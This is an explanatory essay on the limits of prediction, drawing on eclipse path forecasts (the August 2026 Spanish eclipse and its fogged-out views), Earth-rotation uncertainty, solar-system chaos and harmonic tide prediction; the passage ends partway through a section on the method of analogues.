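# Predictability Limits in Complex Systems: When a Simple Model Is Enough and When Prediction Fails

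## What a prediction needs: a target, a tolerance and a horizon

Predictability is how well and how far ahead one can forecast what a system will do. It differs greatly from one quantity to another. Astronomers publish the dates of eclipses centuries in advance, but meteorologists cannot forecast whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. The path of the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 ran over Greenland, Iceland and Spain, according to NASA's *August 12, 2026 Total Solar Eclipse*. Spectators needed forecasts of both where the Moon's shadow would fall and where the sky would be clear.

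NASA published the path of the August 2026 total solar eclipse 39 years ahead, in Espenak's *Fifty Year Canon of Solar Eclipses* (1987), which tabulated the coordinates of every central eclipse (one in which the axis of the Moon's shadow strikes the Earth) through 2035. Espenak's later and finer table, *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* (February 2014), has the centre of the shadow reaching a point in Asturias, in northern Spain, at 20:28 local time, with totality there lasting 109 seconds. Oviedo, the regional capital, is less than 30 kilometres from that point, and La Nueva España's *La oscuridad, lo único que se notó en Oviedo* (2026) reported that the city went dark for 110 seconds. The newspaper may have taken its figure from published predictions rather than timing the darkness, so the match is weaker evidence of the prediction's accuracy than it appears.

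Nobody in Oviedo saw the total eclipse, however, because of fog. In *Weather information*, a guide for eclipse visitors, Spain's national geographic institute (IGN) described average August conditions and cautioned that nobody could forecast the weather so far in advance. OKDIARIO's *Eclipse total del 12 de agosto* (2026) reported that, with less than two weeks to go, meteorologists could still offer only a general trend with low confidence. AEMET, the state meteorological agency, issued its first daily cloud forecast on 7 August, five days before the eclipse. It predicted low cloud along the northern coast, with more uncertainty in Galicia, according to Telecinco's *La Aemet advierte de que las nubes podrían dificultar la visibilidad* (2026).

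That forecast came true, according to Infobae's *Luces y sombras en Asturias* (2026), which described cloud and fog along the whole Asturian coast. El Periódico's *De las nubes en Asturias a la puesta de sol en Baleares* (2026) was less favourable to the forecast. In the hours before the eclipse, people in Oviedo expected clear skies, but from 18:00 thick cloud covered the two main viewing sites. Further east, the bay of Santander stayed clear despite the threat of cloud, while the nearby hill of Peña Cabarga went from sunshine to no visibility. Both accounts can be right, because cloud somewhere along a coast is easier to forecast than cloud over one particular hill.

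### Target quantity, tolerance and prediction horizon

Asking whether "the eclipse" or "the weather" is predictable makes little sense, then, without naming a target quantity and a tolerance. The target quantity is the particular thing being forecast, and the tolerance is the largest error at which the forecast still serves its purpose. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays within that tolerance.

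Whether a prediction is good enough can depend on the tolerance alone. In 1887 the astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer published a catalogue of some 8,000 solar eclipses reaching to the year 2161. Espenak and Meeus (2006) note in *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* that the central lines of his eclipse paths are often hundreds of miles from where modern calculations put them. That error doesn't matter to someone who wants the date of an eclipse, but it is too large for someone choosing a town to watch from, since the path over Asturias was only about 300 kilometres wide.

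| Target quantity, 12 August 2026 | Tolerance | Lead time of a forecast that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the eclipse | One day | 139 years |
| Track of the shadow over northern Spain | A few kilometres | At least 12 years |
| Low cloud on the Asturian coast | The coast as a whole, that evening | 5 days |
| State of the sky at one site in Oviedo | One hill, two minutes | A few hours at most |

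A five-day forecast for a single evening may succeed by luck, so establishing a horizon takes many forecasts checked against many outcomes. AEMET set out to do this for the eclipse by studying how far ahead the European Centre's weather model could forecast clear or nearly clear skies.

The target also has to be specified carefully. AEMET (2026) pointed out in its special bulletin that the Sun would be low in the sky, so the cloud most likely to hide it would be to the west of the observer, perhaps many kilometres away. Even a perfect forecast of the cloud directly above Oviedo would not have been enough to predict whether observers there could see the Sun.

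### The state, the rule and Laplace's intelligence

Most forecasts in physics start from a state and a rule. The state consists of the values of all the variables that determine what a system does next. For a pendulum, these variables are its angle and the speed of its swing. A deterministic rule allows exactly one future for each state. In their review *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues write such a rule as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the state, t is time, and F gives the rate at which each variable changes.

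In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at a single instant, and that can analyse all of it. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain", in the translation quoted in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). Laplace thought the astronomy of his day offered a feeble idea of what this intelligence could do, and that human beings would always remain infinitely far from it.

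Laplace's intelligence knows the complete state of the system and the exact rule it follows, has unlimited power of calculation, and makes forecasts that do not disturb the thing it forecasts. Boffetta and colleagues make the last assumption explicit by considering only an observer outside the system, which avoids the problem of a system that predicts itself. Real forecasters lack all four advantages, and how much each one matters depends on the system. An error in the starting state may stay small for centuries in one system and ruin the forecast within days in another.

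### How errors grow

Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ. In a chaotic system the error after a time t is roughly δ multiplied by e^(λt), where e is about 2.7 and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which nearby states separate. The forecast fails when this error reaches the tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon T:

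T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e.

A simple example is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. An error in the starting number doubles at every step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, and the Lyapunov time is about 1.44 steps. With a starting error of one millionth and a tolerance of one tenth, the formula gives a horizon of about 16.6 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon to about 26.6 steps, a gain of about ten steps, or ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 Lyapunov times.

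A clock that gains one second a day stays within a tolerance of one minute for 60 days. Because its error grows steadily, a clock a thousand times more accurate stays within that tolerance for 60,000 days, or 164 years. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so each thousandfold improvement in initial accuracy adds only the same fixed amount to the horizon. Relaxing the tolerance a thousandfold also adds only that amount. The horizon therefore depends mostly on λ, the rate of exponential growth, and only very weakly on the initial error and the tolerance, as Boffetta and colleagues note.

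The formula assumes that the error stays small, and λ is a long-run average, so on a particular day the error may grow faster or slower. Forecasters can look at the growth directly with an ensemble forecast. They run the model many times from slightly different starting states and read the spread of results as a probability distribution. Once the runs have spread over everything the system normally does, the forecast is no more informative than climatology, the long-run statistics of the quantity. Climatology is therefore the baseline that a forecast has to beat. AEMET's own first guide to the eclipse sky was based on climatology. The agency counted how often the sky had been clear on mid-August evenings over sixteen years, OKDIARIO reported.

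### When a simple model is enough

A simple model here means one with few variables and fixed rules that stands in for a more complicated system. It can be enough when the influences it leaves out are small, when the fine detail averages out, when a few outside forces dominate, or when the horizon is short compared with the Lyapunov time.

Whether an influence is small enough to neglect depends on the tolerance. Espenak left the mountains and valleys along the Moon's edge out of his 2026 table, and estimated that including them would move the limits of the path by about 1 to 3 kilometres and change the duration by 1 to 3 seconds. A family near the middle of the path can ignore this, but an observer at its edge has to account for it because the shift could put them outside the path.

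Averaging can work even when the fine detail is large and violent. No one can track every air molecule in a room, but the pressure on the walls is steady because it reflects the combined effect of an enormous number of collisions. Coarse-graining means replacing fine detail with averages or blocks and modelling only those. It works best where there is scale separation, a gap between fast or small processes and slow or large ones that allows the fast or small ones to be averaged out. Heninger and Johnson observe that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic motion reliably even when one cannot predict its particular course, provided the motion is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. For example, sixteen past Augusts are a guide to the next one only if the climate of those evenings has not changed much.

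A forcing is an outside influence that drives a system. A strong, regular forcing can make even a very complicated system follow the same schedule. The Moon's pull does this to the sea. The yearly cycle of sunlight does it to the air, so we can confidently predict that Spain will be warmer in August 2040 than in January 2040 without knowing the weather on any day of either month.

The last condition follows from the formula. Within one Lyapunov time a small error grows by a factor of less than three, so chaos barely affects a forecast over a shorter period. In the doubling example, the next step is easy to predict. A system can be chaotic over millions of years without the chaos limiting a forecast for the next hundred.

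### Why forecasts fail

Chaos is the best-known reason predictions fail, but they can also fail because data are missing, the rules are wrong or change, the prediction needs too much computing, or people react to the forecast. Telling these causes apart matters because they need different remedies.

A forecast can fail for lack of data even when the system is not chaotic. The order of a shuffled pack of cards determines every card the dealer will turn over, and the rule for dealing is trivial, but a player who cannot see the order cannot name the next card. Seeing the order would make every card predictable, whereas in a chaotic system more precise data extends the forecast horizon only logarithmically. For a gas or an ocean, nobody could record or handle a full description of every particle. Boffetta and colleagues treat this as a limitation separate from chaos and credit it with having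 led to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that works with averages over particles.

Perfect data cannot correct a forecast made with the wrong rule. Espenak and Meeus point out that Oppolzer did not account for changes in the Earth's rotation rate, which shift the paths of ancient eclipses. That rule could be corrected, but correction is harder when the rules themselves change. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the example of an ecosystem, in which species alter how they hunt, hide and breed as the climate and the other species change. A model that fitted the last decade's records may therefore no longer describe the ecosystem.

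Oppolzer's maps were poor because accurate ones would have taken too much computation. To get through thousands of eclipses, he calculated the central line of each at only three points (sunrise, middle and sunset) and drew a circular arc through them. Faster machines have since removed that obstacle for eclipses, but they may not remove it for every process. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome faster than by running the process step by step.

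When people react to a forecast, the forecaster is no longer an outside observer. Infobae reported that on the day of the eclipse, many people in Asturias drove to high ground inland because cloud was forecast on the coast. Cars filled the verges at the Pajares pass, and the authorities closed some access roads elsewhere. The forecast changed the traffic but not the cloud. A prediction of quiet mountain roads, based on past August evenings, would have been wrong. Announcing the jam in advance might have sent drivers elsewhere and made that prediction wrong too.

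Several of these causes usually operate together, and it is often hard to know how much of a forecast's error could be removed. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the highest accuracy that any method could reach and comparing it with what the best existing method achieves. If the gap is small, more work on the method can improve the forecast only slightly. In their hypothetical example, farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, but the weather can be predicted that accurately only ten days ahead. They conclude that spending money on monthly or seasonal forecasts would not help agriculture. This conclusion holds only if the target stays the same. A season's total rainfall may have a different horizon from the rain on a given day.

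### Complex, chaotic and random

People often use these three words as if they all meant "unpredictable", but they name different properties. "Complex" has the least settled meaning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no standard definition, and place complex systems between a mechanical clock, which is simple and accurately predictable, and the roll of dice, which is random. They also hold that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, or else nobody would call them complex. This usage makes complex systems unpredictable by definition. A looser definition calls a system complex if it has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to derive from the parts. Some quantities in such a system may well be easy to forecast.

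A system can be chaotic without being complex in this sense. The doubling rule has one variable and can be stated in one sentence, yet forecasts of it fail within a few dozen steps. Boffetta and colleagues would still call it complex, because they measure complexity by how unpredictable a system is and how far the record of its behavior can be compressed. A repeating record can be compressed to one cycle, but a chaotic one cannot. Their definition suits their purpose, though it puts the doubling rule in the same class as pure chance.

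A chaotic process is hard to forecast because nobody knows its present state exactly, even though that state allows only one future. In a random process, several futures are possible even when the state is known exactly. It can be very difficult to tell the two apart from measurements alone. A random process can still be forecast well if the forecaster picks the right target. Nobody can reliably predict the next roll of a fair die, but the average of ten thousand rolls will fall within 0.05 of 3.5 more than 99 times in 100.

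## Eclipses: a many-body system described by a few variables

The Earth alone contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and the other planets pull on both it and the Moon. Yet the dates of eclipses follow from three periods in the Moon's motion, and Babylonian astronomers used a cycle built on them about two thousand years before Newton published his theory of gravity. Modern astronomers use a fuller model, but even that describes each large body with only six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity.

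### The Saros cycle

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth and casts its shadow on the Earth. This can only happen at new moon, but most new moons bring no eclipse, because the Moon's orbit tilts about five degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit and the shadow usually passes above or below the Earth. For an eclipse to happen, the new moon has to fall near a node, one of the two points where the Moon's path crosses that plane.

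The Moon's distance determines what people on the central line see. Espenak's *Eclipses and the Moon's Orbit* gives average distances of 363,396 kilometres at perigee, the nearest point of the orbit, and 405,504 kilometres at the farthest point. A near Moon covers the whole Sun, producing a total eclipse, while a distant one leaves a bright ring of the Sun visible around its edge, producing an annular eclipse.

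Each of these three conditions has its own month. The lengths below come from Espenak's *Eclipses and the Saros*.

| Month | The Moon returns to | Length in days | Number in one Saros | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synodic | New moon | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Draconic | The same node | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.36 |
| Anomalistic | Perigee | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.54 |

The Moon is new again 6,585.32 days (about 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours) after a solar eclipse. It is then within an hour of the same position relative to the node and about five hours from the same position relative to perigee, so a very similar eclipse occurs. This interval is called the Saros.

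The Earth turns about 116 degrees in the extra 0.32 of a day, so the next eclipse's shadow lands roughly a third of the way around the world to the west. After three cycles, or 54 years and about a month, the extra fractions add up to almost a full day, and the path returns to nearly the same longitude.

One Saros before the eclipse of 12 August 2026, on 1 August 2008, a total eclipse crossed Siberia, Mongolia and China. The next in the series will cross Greenland, Canada and the northern United States on 23 August 2044. Several such series run at once, so a country can have eclipses less than 18 years apart. Spain will have two from other series soon after 2026, a total eclipse on 2 August 2027 and an annular one on 26 January 2028 (ESA, *Total solar eclipse 12 August 2026*, 2026).

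The months do not match exactly, so at each return the new moon comes about 52 minutes early relative to the node, and in that time the Moon moves about half a degree. As these shifts add up, a series that opens with partial eclipses near one pole moves across the globe through total or annular ones and ends with partial eclipses near the other pole, after 70 or more eclipses and over 1,200 years.

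The Babylonians found the eclipse cycle from past records, without a model of what the Moon was or why it moved. *Measurement of the Earth's rotation* (Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk, 2016) describes clay tablets that group eclipses at 18-year intervals, and others that give a predicted time for an eclipse to begin. Three periods are enough to predict the date of an eclipse, but not its exact path.

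### How astronomers compute the path

To find the path, astronomers start from an ephemeris, a table of computed positions for the Sun, Moon and planets. They compute it by choosing a starting position and velocity for each body, then using Newton's equations, with small corrections from general relativity, to calculate the gravitational pull of every body on every other. They move all the bodies forward by a short time step and repeat. According to *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012), a step of half a day is short enough for the whole solar system, including fast-moving Mercury.

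They then compare the computed positions with measurements, adjust the starting values to reduce the differences, and run the calculation again. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, fitted the orbits this way to observations from the ground and spacecraft. Their DE440 ephemeris covers the years 1550 to 2650.

The best measurements of the Moon come from lasers. Observatories fire pulses at reflectors that Apollo astronauts and Soviet rovers left on the surface, and time the round trip, which takes about two and a half seconds. Stations have done this regularly since 1969, and *The new lunar ephemeris INPOP17a and its application to fundamental physics* (2017) puts the current accuracy at the millimetre level. A millimetre of distance changes the round trip by about seven trillionths of a second. Groups in the United States, France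 and Russia each maintain their own ephemeris and fit it to decades of these measurements, as *Definition and Realization of the International Lunar Reference Frame* (2025) describes.

The next step is geometry. A straight line from the centre of the Sun through the centre of the Moon gives the axis of the shadow, and the centre of the eclipse lies where that axis meets the Earth. Because the Sun is larger than the Moon, the full shadow is a cone that narrows to a point. By similar triangles, its length is

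L = r × D / (R − r)

where r is the Moon's radius (1,737 kilometres), R the Sun's radius (about 696,000 kilometres) and D the distance between them (on average about 149.2 million kilometres). This gives a cone about 373,000 kilometres long. The Moon's own distance varies on both sides of that figure, which is why some eclipses are total and others annular.

Repeating the calculation for each minute gives the shadow's path through space. The last step is to work out how far the Earth has turned at each moment, which determines the places that lie under the shadow.

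The Spanish Astronomical Observatory made these calculations for the August 2026 eclipse, and ESA published the resulting map in May. The map showed the shadow crossing the Iberian Peninsula between 20:27 and 20:32 local time. In León, totality began at 20:28, according to NASA's *A Sunflower's View of Totality*, and the partial phase that followed ended at 21:22, minutes before sunset. Further east, the Sun set while the Moon still covered part of it.

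### What the model leaves out, and why it needs the Sun

Six numbers per body are enough because a nearly spherical object pulls on distant objects almost exactly as if all its mass were at its centre. Astronomers can calculate the effect of Venus on the Earth without knowing where its mountains are. Laskar notes that they can treat the planets as points and ignore the mass that the Sun steadily loses.

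The Earth and Moon are too close together for such a rough treatment. Their ephemerides have to include the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation and gradually push the Moon outwards, and the motion of the Moon's liquid core. How much of this detail helps depends on the period the forecast covers. Friction between the Moon's core and the surrounding rock damps their relative motion forward in time, so when Park and colleagues ran the calculation backward, that motion grew without limit. They therefore made a second ephemeris, DE441, without this damping. It is less accurate for the present century but covers about 30,000 years, from −13,200 to 17,191.

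The Sun's pull on the Moon, by contrast, is too important to omit, since it is about twice as strong as the Earth's. The Moon stays with the Earth because the Sun gives both almost the same acceleration, so they orbit the Sun together. The small difference between these accelerations disturbs the Moon's orbit around the Earth. It is at most about one per cent of the acceleration that the Earth's pull gives the Moon.

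That one per cent is why the months in the table differ. If the Earth and Moon were two isolated points, the Moon would return to the same node and to perigee in the same time, about 27.3 days. The Sun's disturbance moves the nodes around the orbit once every 18.6 years and turns the direction of perigee around once every 8.9 years. Because the nodes move, the eclipse seasons, the times of year when eclipses can happen, come about 19 days earlier each year. A two-body model would keep these seasons fixed, so within five years it would predict eclipses midway between the real seasons, when none can occur.

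The simple model of an eclipse has at least three bodies in it, and no general formula gives the motion of three bodies for all time. Henri Poincaré proved in the 1890s that the series astronomers used for planetary motion generally diverge, meaning that adding more terms eventually makes the answer worse. But as Laskar recounts, Poincaré also pointed out that the first terms shrink quickly, and that astronomers who stop there get an approximation good enough for practical use over a long time. A forecaster can therefore infer very little from the lack of an exact solution about how far ahead an approximate one will work.

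### Delta T: the Earth as an unreliable clock

The Earth's rotation is the least certain part of a long-range eclipse forecast. An ephemeris uses Terrestrial Time, a uniform scale that atomic clocks now provide. Universal Time follows the Earth's rotation, which varies in speed. Terrestrial Time minus Universal Time is called Delta T, and it is now about 69 seconds.

An error in Delta T puts the wrong part of the Earth beneath the Moon's shadow, even when the shadow's position in space is correct. The equator is 40,075 kilometres around and turns once in 86,400 seconds, so each second of error moves the predicted path east or west by about 0.46 kilometres at the equator and about 0.34 kilometres at the latitude of Oviedo. A forecaster who left out Delta T altogether would have misplaced the August 2026 path there by about 23 kilometres.

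Over a few decades the errors are small. If the average day turns out one millisecond longer than expected for ten years, Delta T drifts by 3.7 seconds and the path by 1.7 kilometres at the equator. Over many centuries they grow much faster. Stephenson and colleagues found that the day has lengthened by an average of 1.78 milliseconds per century since 720 BC. After t centuries each day is 1.78t milliseconds longer, and a century contains 36,525 days. Adding up the excess gives

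½ × 0.00178 × 36,525 × t² ≈ 32.5t² seconds

Their best-fitting curve is Delta T = −320 + 32.5t², with Delta T in seconds and t in centuries from 1825. Around 700 BC, Delta T is more than five hours, so an astronomer who assumed that the length of the day was constant would place an eclipse seen in Babylon thousands of kilometres from the city.

Tides alone would lengthen the day by 2.3 milliseconds per century, which is more than the observed rate, so something else must be speeding up the rotation slightly. Stephenson and colleagues attribute this partly to the slow rebound of land that ice sheets once pressed down, which makes the Earth slightly rounder, and partly to the exchange of spin between the liquid core and the mantle, the thick layer of rock around it. Nobody can yet calculate either effect well enough to forecast the length of the day centuries ahead.

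Stephenson and colleagues measured Earth's past rotation from eclipse records. For each timed record, they computed when the eclipse should have happened in Terrestrial Time and compared it with the local time the observer wrote down. Records without a time can also help. In July 1330, a chronicler at the monastery of Zbraslav, in Bohemia, described a Sun reduced to a sliver like a three-night-old Moon. A Delta T between 900 and 1,220 seconds would have made that eclipse total at Zbraslav, so the true value must lie outside that range. Historians sometimes date a damaged record by assuming a value of Delta T, and using such a record to measure Delta T would be circular. For this reason, the team excluded a Babylonian eclipse of 10 BC from its fit.

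The best evidence for eclipses about 1,000 years ago comes from astronomers in Baghdad and Cairo, who worked out the time from the height of the Sun. Their solar timings scatter by about 5 minutes around the fitted curve. If the errors of some twenty timings are independent, the average is accurate to about 5 / √20, or roughly one minute, during which the Earth's surface turns about 30 kilometres at the equator. This estimate is optimistic because errors shared by all the observers would not average out, but it is still small compared with the width of many eclipse paths.

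A forecast 1,000 years ahead is considerably worse because no observations can correct it. The formula gives a Delta T of about 73 minutes for the year 3026. The stated uncertainty in the trend's coefficient (32.5 ± 0.6) contributes an error of only about a minute and a half. But the formula fits badly around the year 1000, where nearly all the Arab solar timings fall below it. Stephenson and colleagues suspect a slow oscillation with a period of about 1,500 years, and integrating their expression for it gives a swing of nearly 6 minutes on either side of the trend. They warn that the oscillation may not be real, and call extending the curve even to the year 2500 "somewhat conjectural".

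*Addendum 2020 to 'Measurement of the Earth's rotation'* added more historical eclipses and lowered the estimate of the Earth's rotational deceleration from 4.7 × 10⁻²² to 4.59 × 10⁻²² radians per second squared. With the rest of the formula unchanged, this reduces the predicted Delta T for 3026 by two or three minutes, which is more than the stated uncertainty of the earlier trend. A change in the Earth itself could have a larger effect. If the non-tidal speeding-up stopped today, Delta T in 1,000 years would be about 16 minutes larger than the 2016 formula predicts.

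An error of 6 minutes moves the path by about 170 kilometres at the equator, and an error of 16 minutes moves it by about 440. A forecaster can therefore give the date of an eclipse in the year 3026 with great confidence, but cannot be sure that a particular city will have two minutes of darkness. Uncertainty in the Moon's orbit adds much less error. Laser ranging measures the tidal change in the Moon's motion to about one part in 900, and if that change stays constant, the resulting error after 1,000 years is about three seconds.

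### Chaos in the same solar system

The orbits that make eclipses predictable are chaotic. Laskar found this in 1989 by averaging out the planets' motion around the Sun and keeping only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of their orbits. The averaged equations still had 153,824 terms, but because they described only slow changes, he could advance them 500 years at a time instead of half a day. This let a computer cover 200 million years in a few hours. He found that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, and Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the figure with a direct calculation in 1992.

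In Laskar's example, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. After 10 million years it is about 150 metres. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so nobody could predict which side of the Sun the Earth would be on.

Better measurements would help only a little. Zeebe (2015), in *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, calculates that an initial error of one millimetre reaches the same size after 163 million years, so starting 15,000 times more accurately extends the horizon by less than two thirds. According to Batygin and Laughlin (2008), in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System*, forecasting the Earth's position 500 million years ahead to within 150 metres would require knowing its present position to within about 10⁻⁴² metres, far less than the width of an atomic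 nucleus (about 10⁻¹⁴ metres).

Orbital chaos has almost no effect on the forecast of an eclipse in the year 3026. With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, a small error is multiplied by e^(1,000/5,000,000) over 1,000 years, an increase of about 0.02 per cent. Uncertainty about the Earth's rotation limits the forecast far sooner. Even if the trend in Delta T held steady, its stated uncertainty would reach half a day after about 27,000 years, and a forecaster would no longer know which side of the Earth would face the eclipse.

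Beyond 100 million years, astronomers can still forecast probabilities. In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, Laskar and Gastineau (2009) simulated 2,501 versions of the solar system 5 billion years into the future. The size of Mercury's starting orbit varied by less than a metre between versions, so all of them were consistent with what astronomers knew. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, and in many of those Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. In the rest, the planets carried on much as they do now.

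In one run, Mercury's orbit became more elongated, then Mars's did, and after about 3.4 billion years the whole inner solar system became unstable. Laskar and Gastineau restarted the calculation near that point with 201 slightly different versions. Mars collided with the Earth in 29 of them, Venus did in 18, and Mars left the solar system in five. These counts apply only once the instability has begun, so they are not the Earth's current odds of a collision.

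The 1 per cent depends heavily on a seemingly negligible correction from general relativity, which turns the long axis of Mercury's orbit by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). This extra turning keeps Mercury's orbit from rotating in step with Jupiter's. Laskar reports that with purely Newtonian gravity, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rises to about 60 per cent.

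The 2009 runs also treated the solar system as isolated, although other stars pass by. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) estimates that about 19 stars come within a parsec (3.26 light years) of the Sun every million years. Most have no noticeable effect on the planets. To study the exceptions, Kaib and Raymond simulated 2,000 solar systems, each with a stellar encounter so strong that the Sun has only a 5 per cent chance of experiencing one like it in the next 5 billion years. Just over 11 per cent of them lost at least one planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a chance of about 0.56 per cent that a passing star will destabilise the planets, which raises the total risk by 50 to 80 per cent over earlier estimates. Kaib and Raymond put the chance that the Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system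 at about 0.2 per cent.

Passing stars also disturb the giant planets, whose orbits are very regular when the solar system is modeled in isolation. The rate at which Jupiter's orbit slowly turns varied about 1,000 times more across simulations with a realistic sequence of stellar encounters than across simulations where the stars had almost no mass. Measuring the planets more precisely would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the Sun's future encounters with stars, which nobody can list.

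These probabilities are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Of 1,000 runs with typical encounters with passing stars, five lost a planet, against one in the comparison set. Both rates are below the 1 per cent that earlier work would predict from the planets' own motions. Kaib and Raymond think this may be chance, but it may also come from their method of calculation, which can underestimate how often Mercury's orbit becomes unstable. They repeated one set of strong encounters with a different program and got similar results, which supports the estimate for passing stars more than the total. They also left out encounters with giant gas clouds, whose effect on the planets is still unknown.

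## Tides: forecasting from past records

The Moon and Sun cause the tides, and astronomers can compute the positions of both bodies centuries ahead. The sea is much harder to describe than their orbits because it is turbulent and its motion depends on the shape of every coast and seabed. Laplace worked out the equations for how the sea responds to the Moon and Sun, but *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) explains that they are hard to solve for a real harbour, partly because nobody knows the boundaries of the water well enough. Hydrographic offices still publish tide tables years ahead by using past measurements of the water level.

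This works because the forcing is regular and because friction erases the sea's memory of its starting state. A child's swing behaves in a similar way. If a parent pushes at a steady rhythm, the swing settles into that rhythm whether it started high or low. For a simple system with friction and a regular push, the displacement at time t is

x(t) = C e^(−γt) cos(ω₀t − θ) + A cos(ωt − φ)

The first term depends on the starting state through C and θ, and friction makes it die away at the rate γ. The second term has the same frequency ω as the push and lasts as long as the push does. An error in the starting state therefore shrinks, whereas in a chaotic system it grows. The sea's eddies are chaotic, but they barely change the water level at a tide gauge. A forecaster mostly needs to know the frequencies of the forcing and the size and delay of the sea's response.

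### Harmonic analysis

The frequencies of the tide are known from astronomy. The size and delay of the water's response at each frequency depend on how water moves through a particular ocean and bay, according to Parker's *Tidal Analysis and Prediction* (2007), a manual from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Oceanographers find both by harmonic analysis, which treats the tide at a port as a sum of cosine waves called constituents and fits them to the port's record of water levels.

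The largest solar constituent, S2, peaks twice every 24 hours. The largest lunar one, M2, peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, as NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* explains, because the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns and a port needs the extra time to catch up with it. A model with only these two constituents is

h(t) = H + A₁ cos(ω₁t − φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t − φ₂)

where h is the water level, H its mean, A₁ and A₂ the amplitudes and φ₁ and φ₂ the lags. Each ω is 360 degrees divided by the period, which is 12.4206 hours for M2 and 12 hours for S2.

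To fit the model, the analyst rewrites each wave as a cos ωt + b sin ωt. A computer then finds the mean level H and the four coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences from the measured heights. Suppose the fit gives H = 2.00 metres, with a = 0.80 and b = 0.60 for M2, and a = 0.24 and b = 0.32 for S2. The amplitude of each wave is √(a² + b²), or 1.00 metre for M2 and 0.40 metres for S2. The lags, from tan φ = b/a, are 36.9 and 53.1 degrees. For a time 100 days after the start of the record, t is 2,400 hours and the predicted level is 2.00 + 0.71 + 0.24 = 2.95 metres.

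When the two waves peak together, high water reaches 3.40 metres (a spring tide). About a week later, the peak of one coincides with the trough of the other, and high water reaches only 2.60 metres (a neap tide). The pattern repeats every 14.8 days, half the time from one new moon to the next. The record should be at least about that long, because over a few days the relative timing of the two waves changes too little for the fit to separate them reliably.

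If the fitted amplitude of M2 is 2 centimetres too large, it adds at most 2 centimetres of error to a prediction, whether for next week or for ten years from now. This is why tide tables can cover dates so far ahead.

NOAA normally uses 37 constituents and adjusts their amplitudes for the year of the prediction, to allow for the slow movement of the Moon's nodes. It needs at least 30 days of data to capture most of the cycles and a year to observe all 37 directly. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin found that 10 or 20 constituents were enough for good predictions, and built a machine of gears and pulleys to add them up. Digital computers replaced such machines in the 1960s.

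### What a tide table leaves out

Tide predictions can be very close to measured water levels in ordinary weather. Ocean Motion's *Observing and Predicting Tides* shows the two matching well at Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, from 5 to 7 May 2004.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 29 October 2012, during Hurricane Sandy, the water at the Battery, the southern tip of Manhattan, stood 4.23 metres above the local chart level (the average height of each day's lower low tide), according to the National Weather Service. The predicted tide was 1.42 metres. The other 2.81 metres was storm surge, the rise in water level caused by wind and low air pressure. According to the agency's flood guide, water reaches the walkway between the Battery's ferry terminals at 3.32 metres. The tide alone would have stayed 1.9 metres below the walkway, but with the surge the walkway was under nearly a metre of water.

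Adding more constituents would not have helped, because hurricanes do not recur at astronomical frequencies. A tide table can include the average effect of the seasons through a constituent with a period of one year, but predicting the surge from a particular storm requires a weather forecast. Adding the forecast surge to the table's prediction gives only an approximate water level, because surge and tide affect each other in shallow water.

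Unusual conditions during the recording period can distort the fit. Parker warns that high river flow reduces the range of the tide, so constituents fitted to data from a flood season will predict high waters that are too low for the rest of the year.

### The method of analogues

Harmonic analysis requires knowing the frequencies in advance. A forecaster who knows nothing about how a system works can still search its record for a past state similar to the present one and predict that the same thing will follow. This is called the method of analogues, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz formalized it mathematically. The Babylonians used a version of it to predict eclipses from the Saros cycle. Cecconi and colleagues note that weather forecasters relied on remembered weather patterns until the First World War.

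Suppose the record holds M states, x₁ to x_M, where x_M is the present state. The forecaster looks for an earlier state x_k within ε of x_M, excluding the states just before the present, which are bound to be similar. The forecast for T steps ahead is x_(k+T), the state that came T steps after the match. In a chaotic system, the mismatch grows as a measurement error would, so a closer match gives a longer forecast horizon.

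The difficulty is finding a close match. For a system that keeps returning close to its past states, Kac's lemma gives the average time between returns. If the system spends a fraction p of its time in some small region of its possible states, it is there about pM times in M steps, so the average gap between visits is M/(pM), or 1/p, steps.

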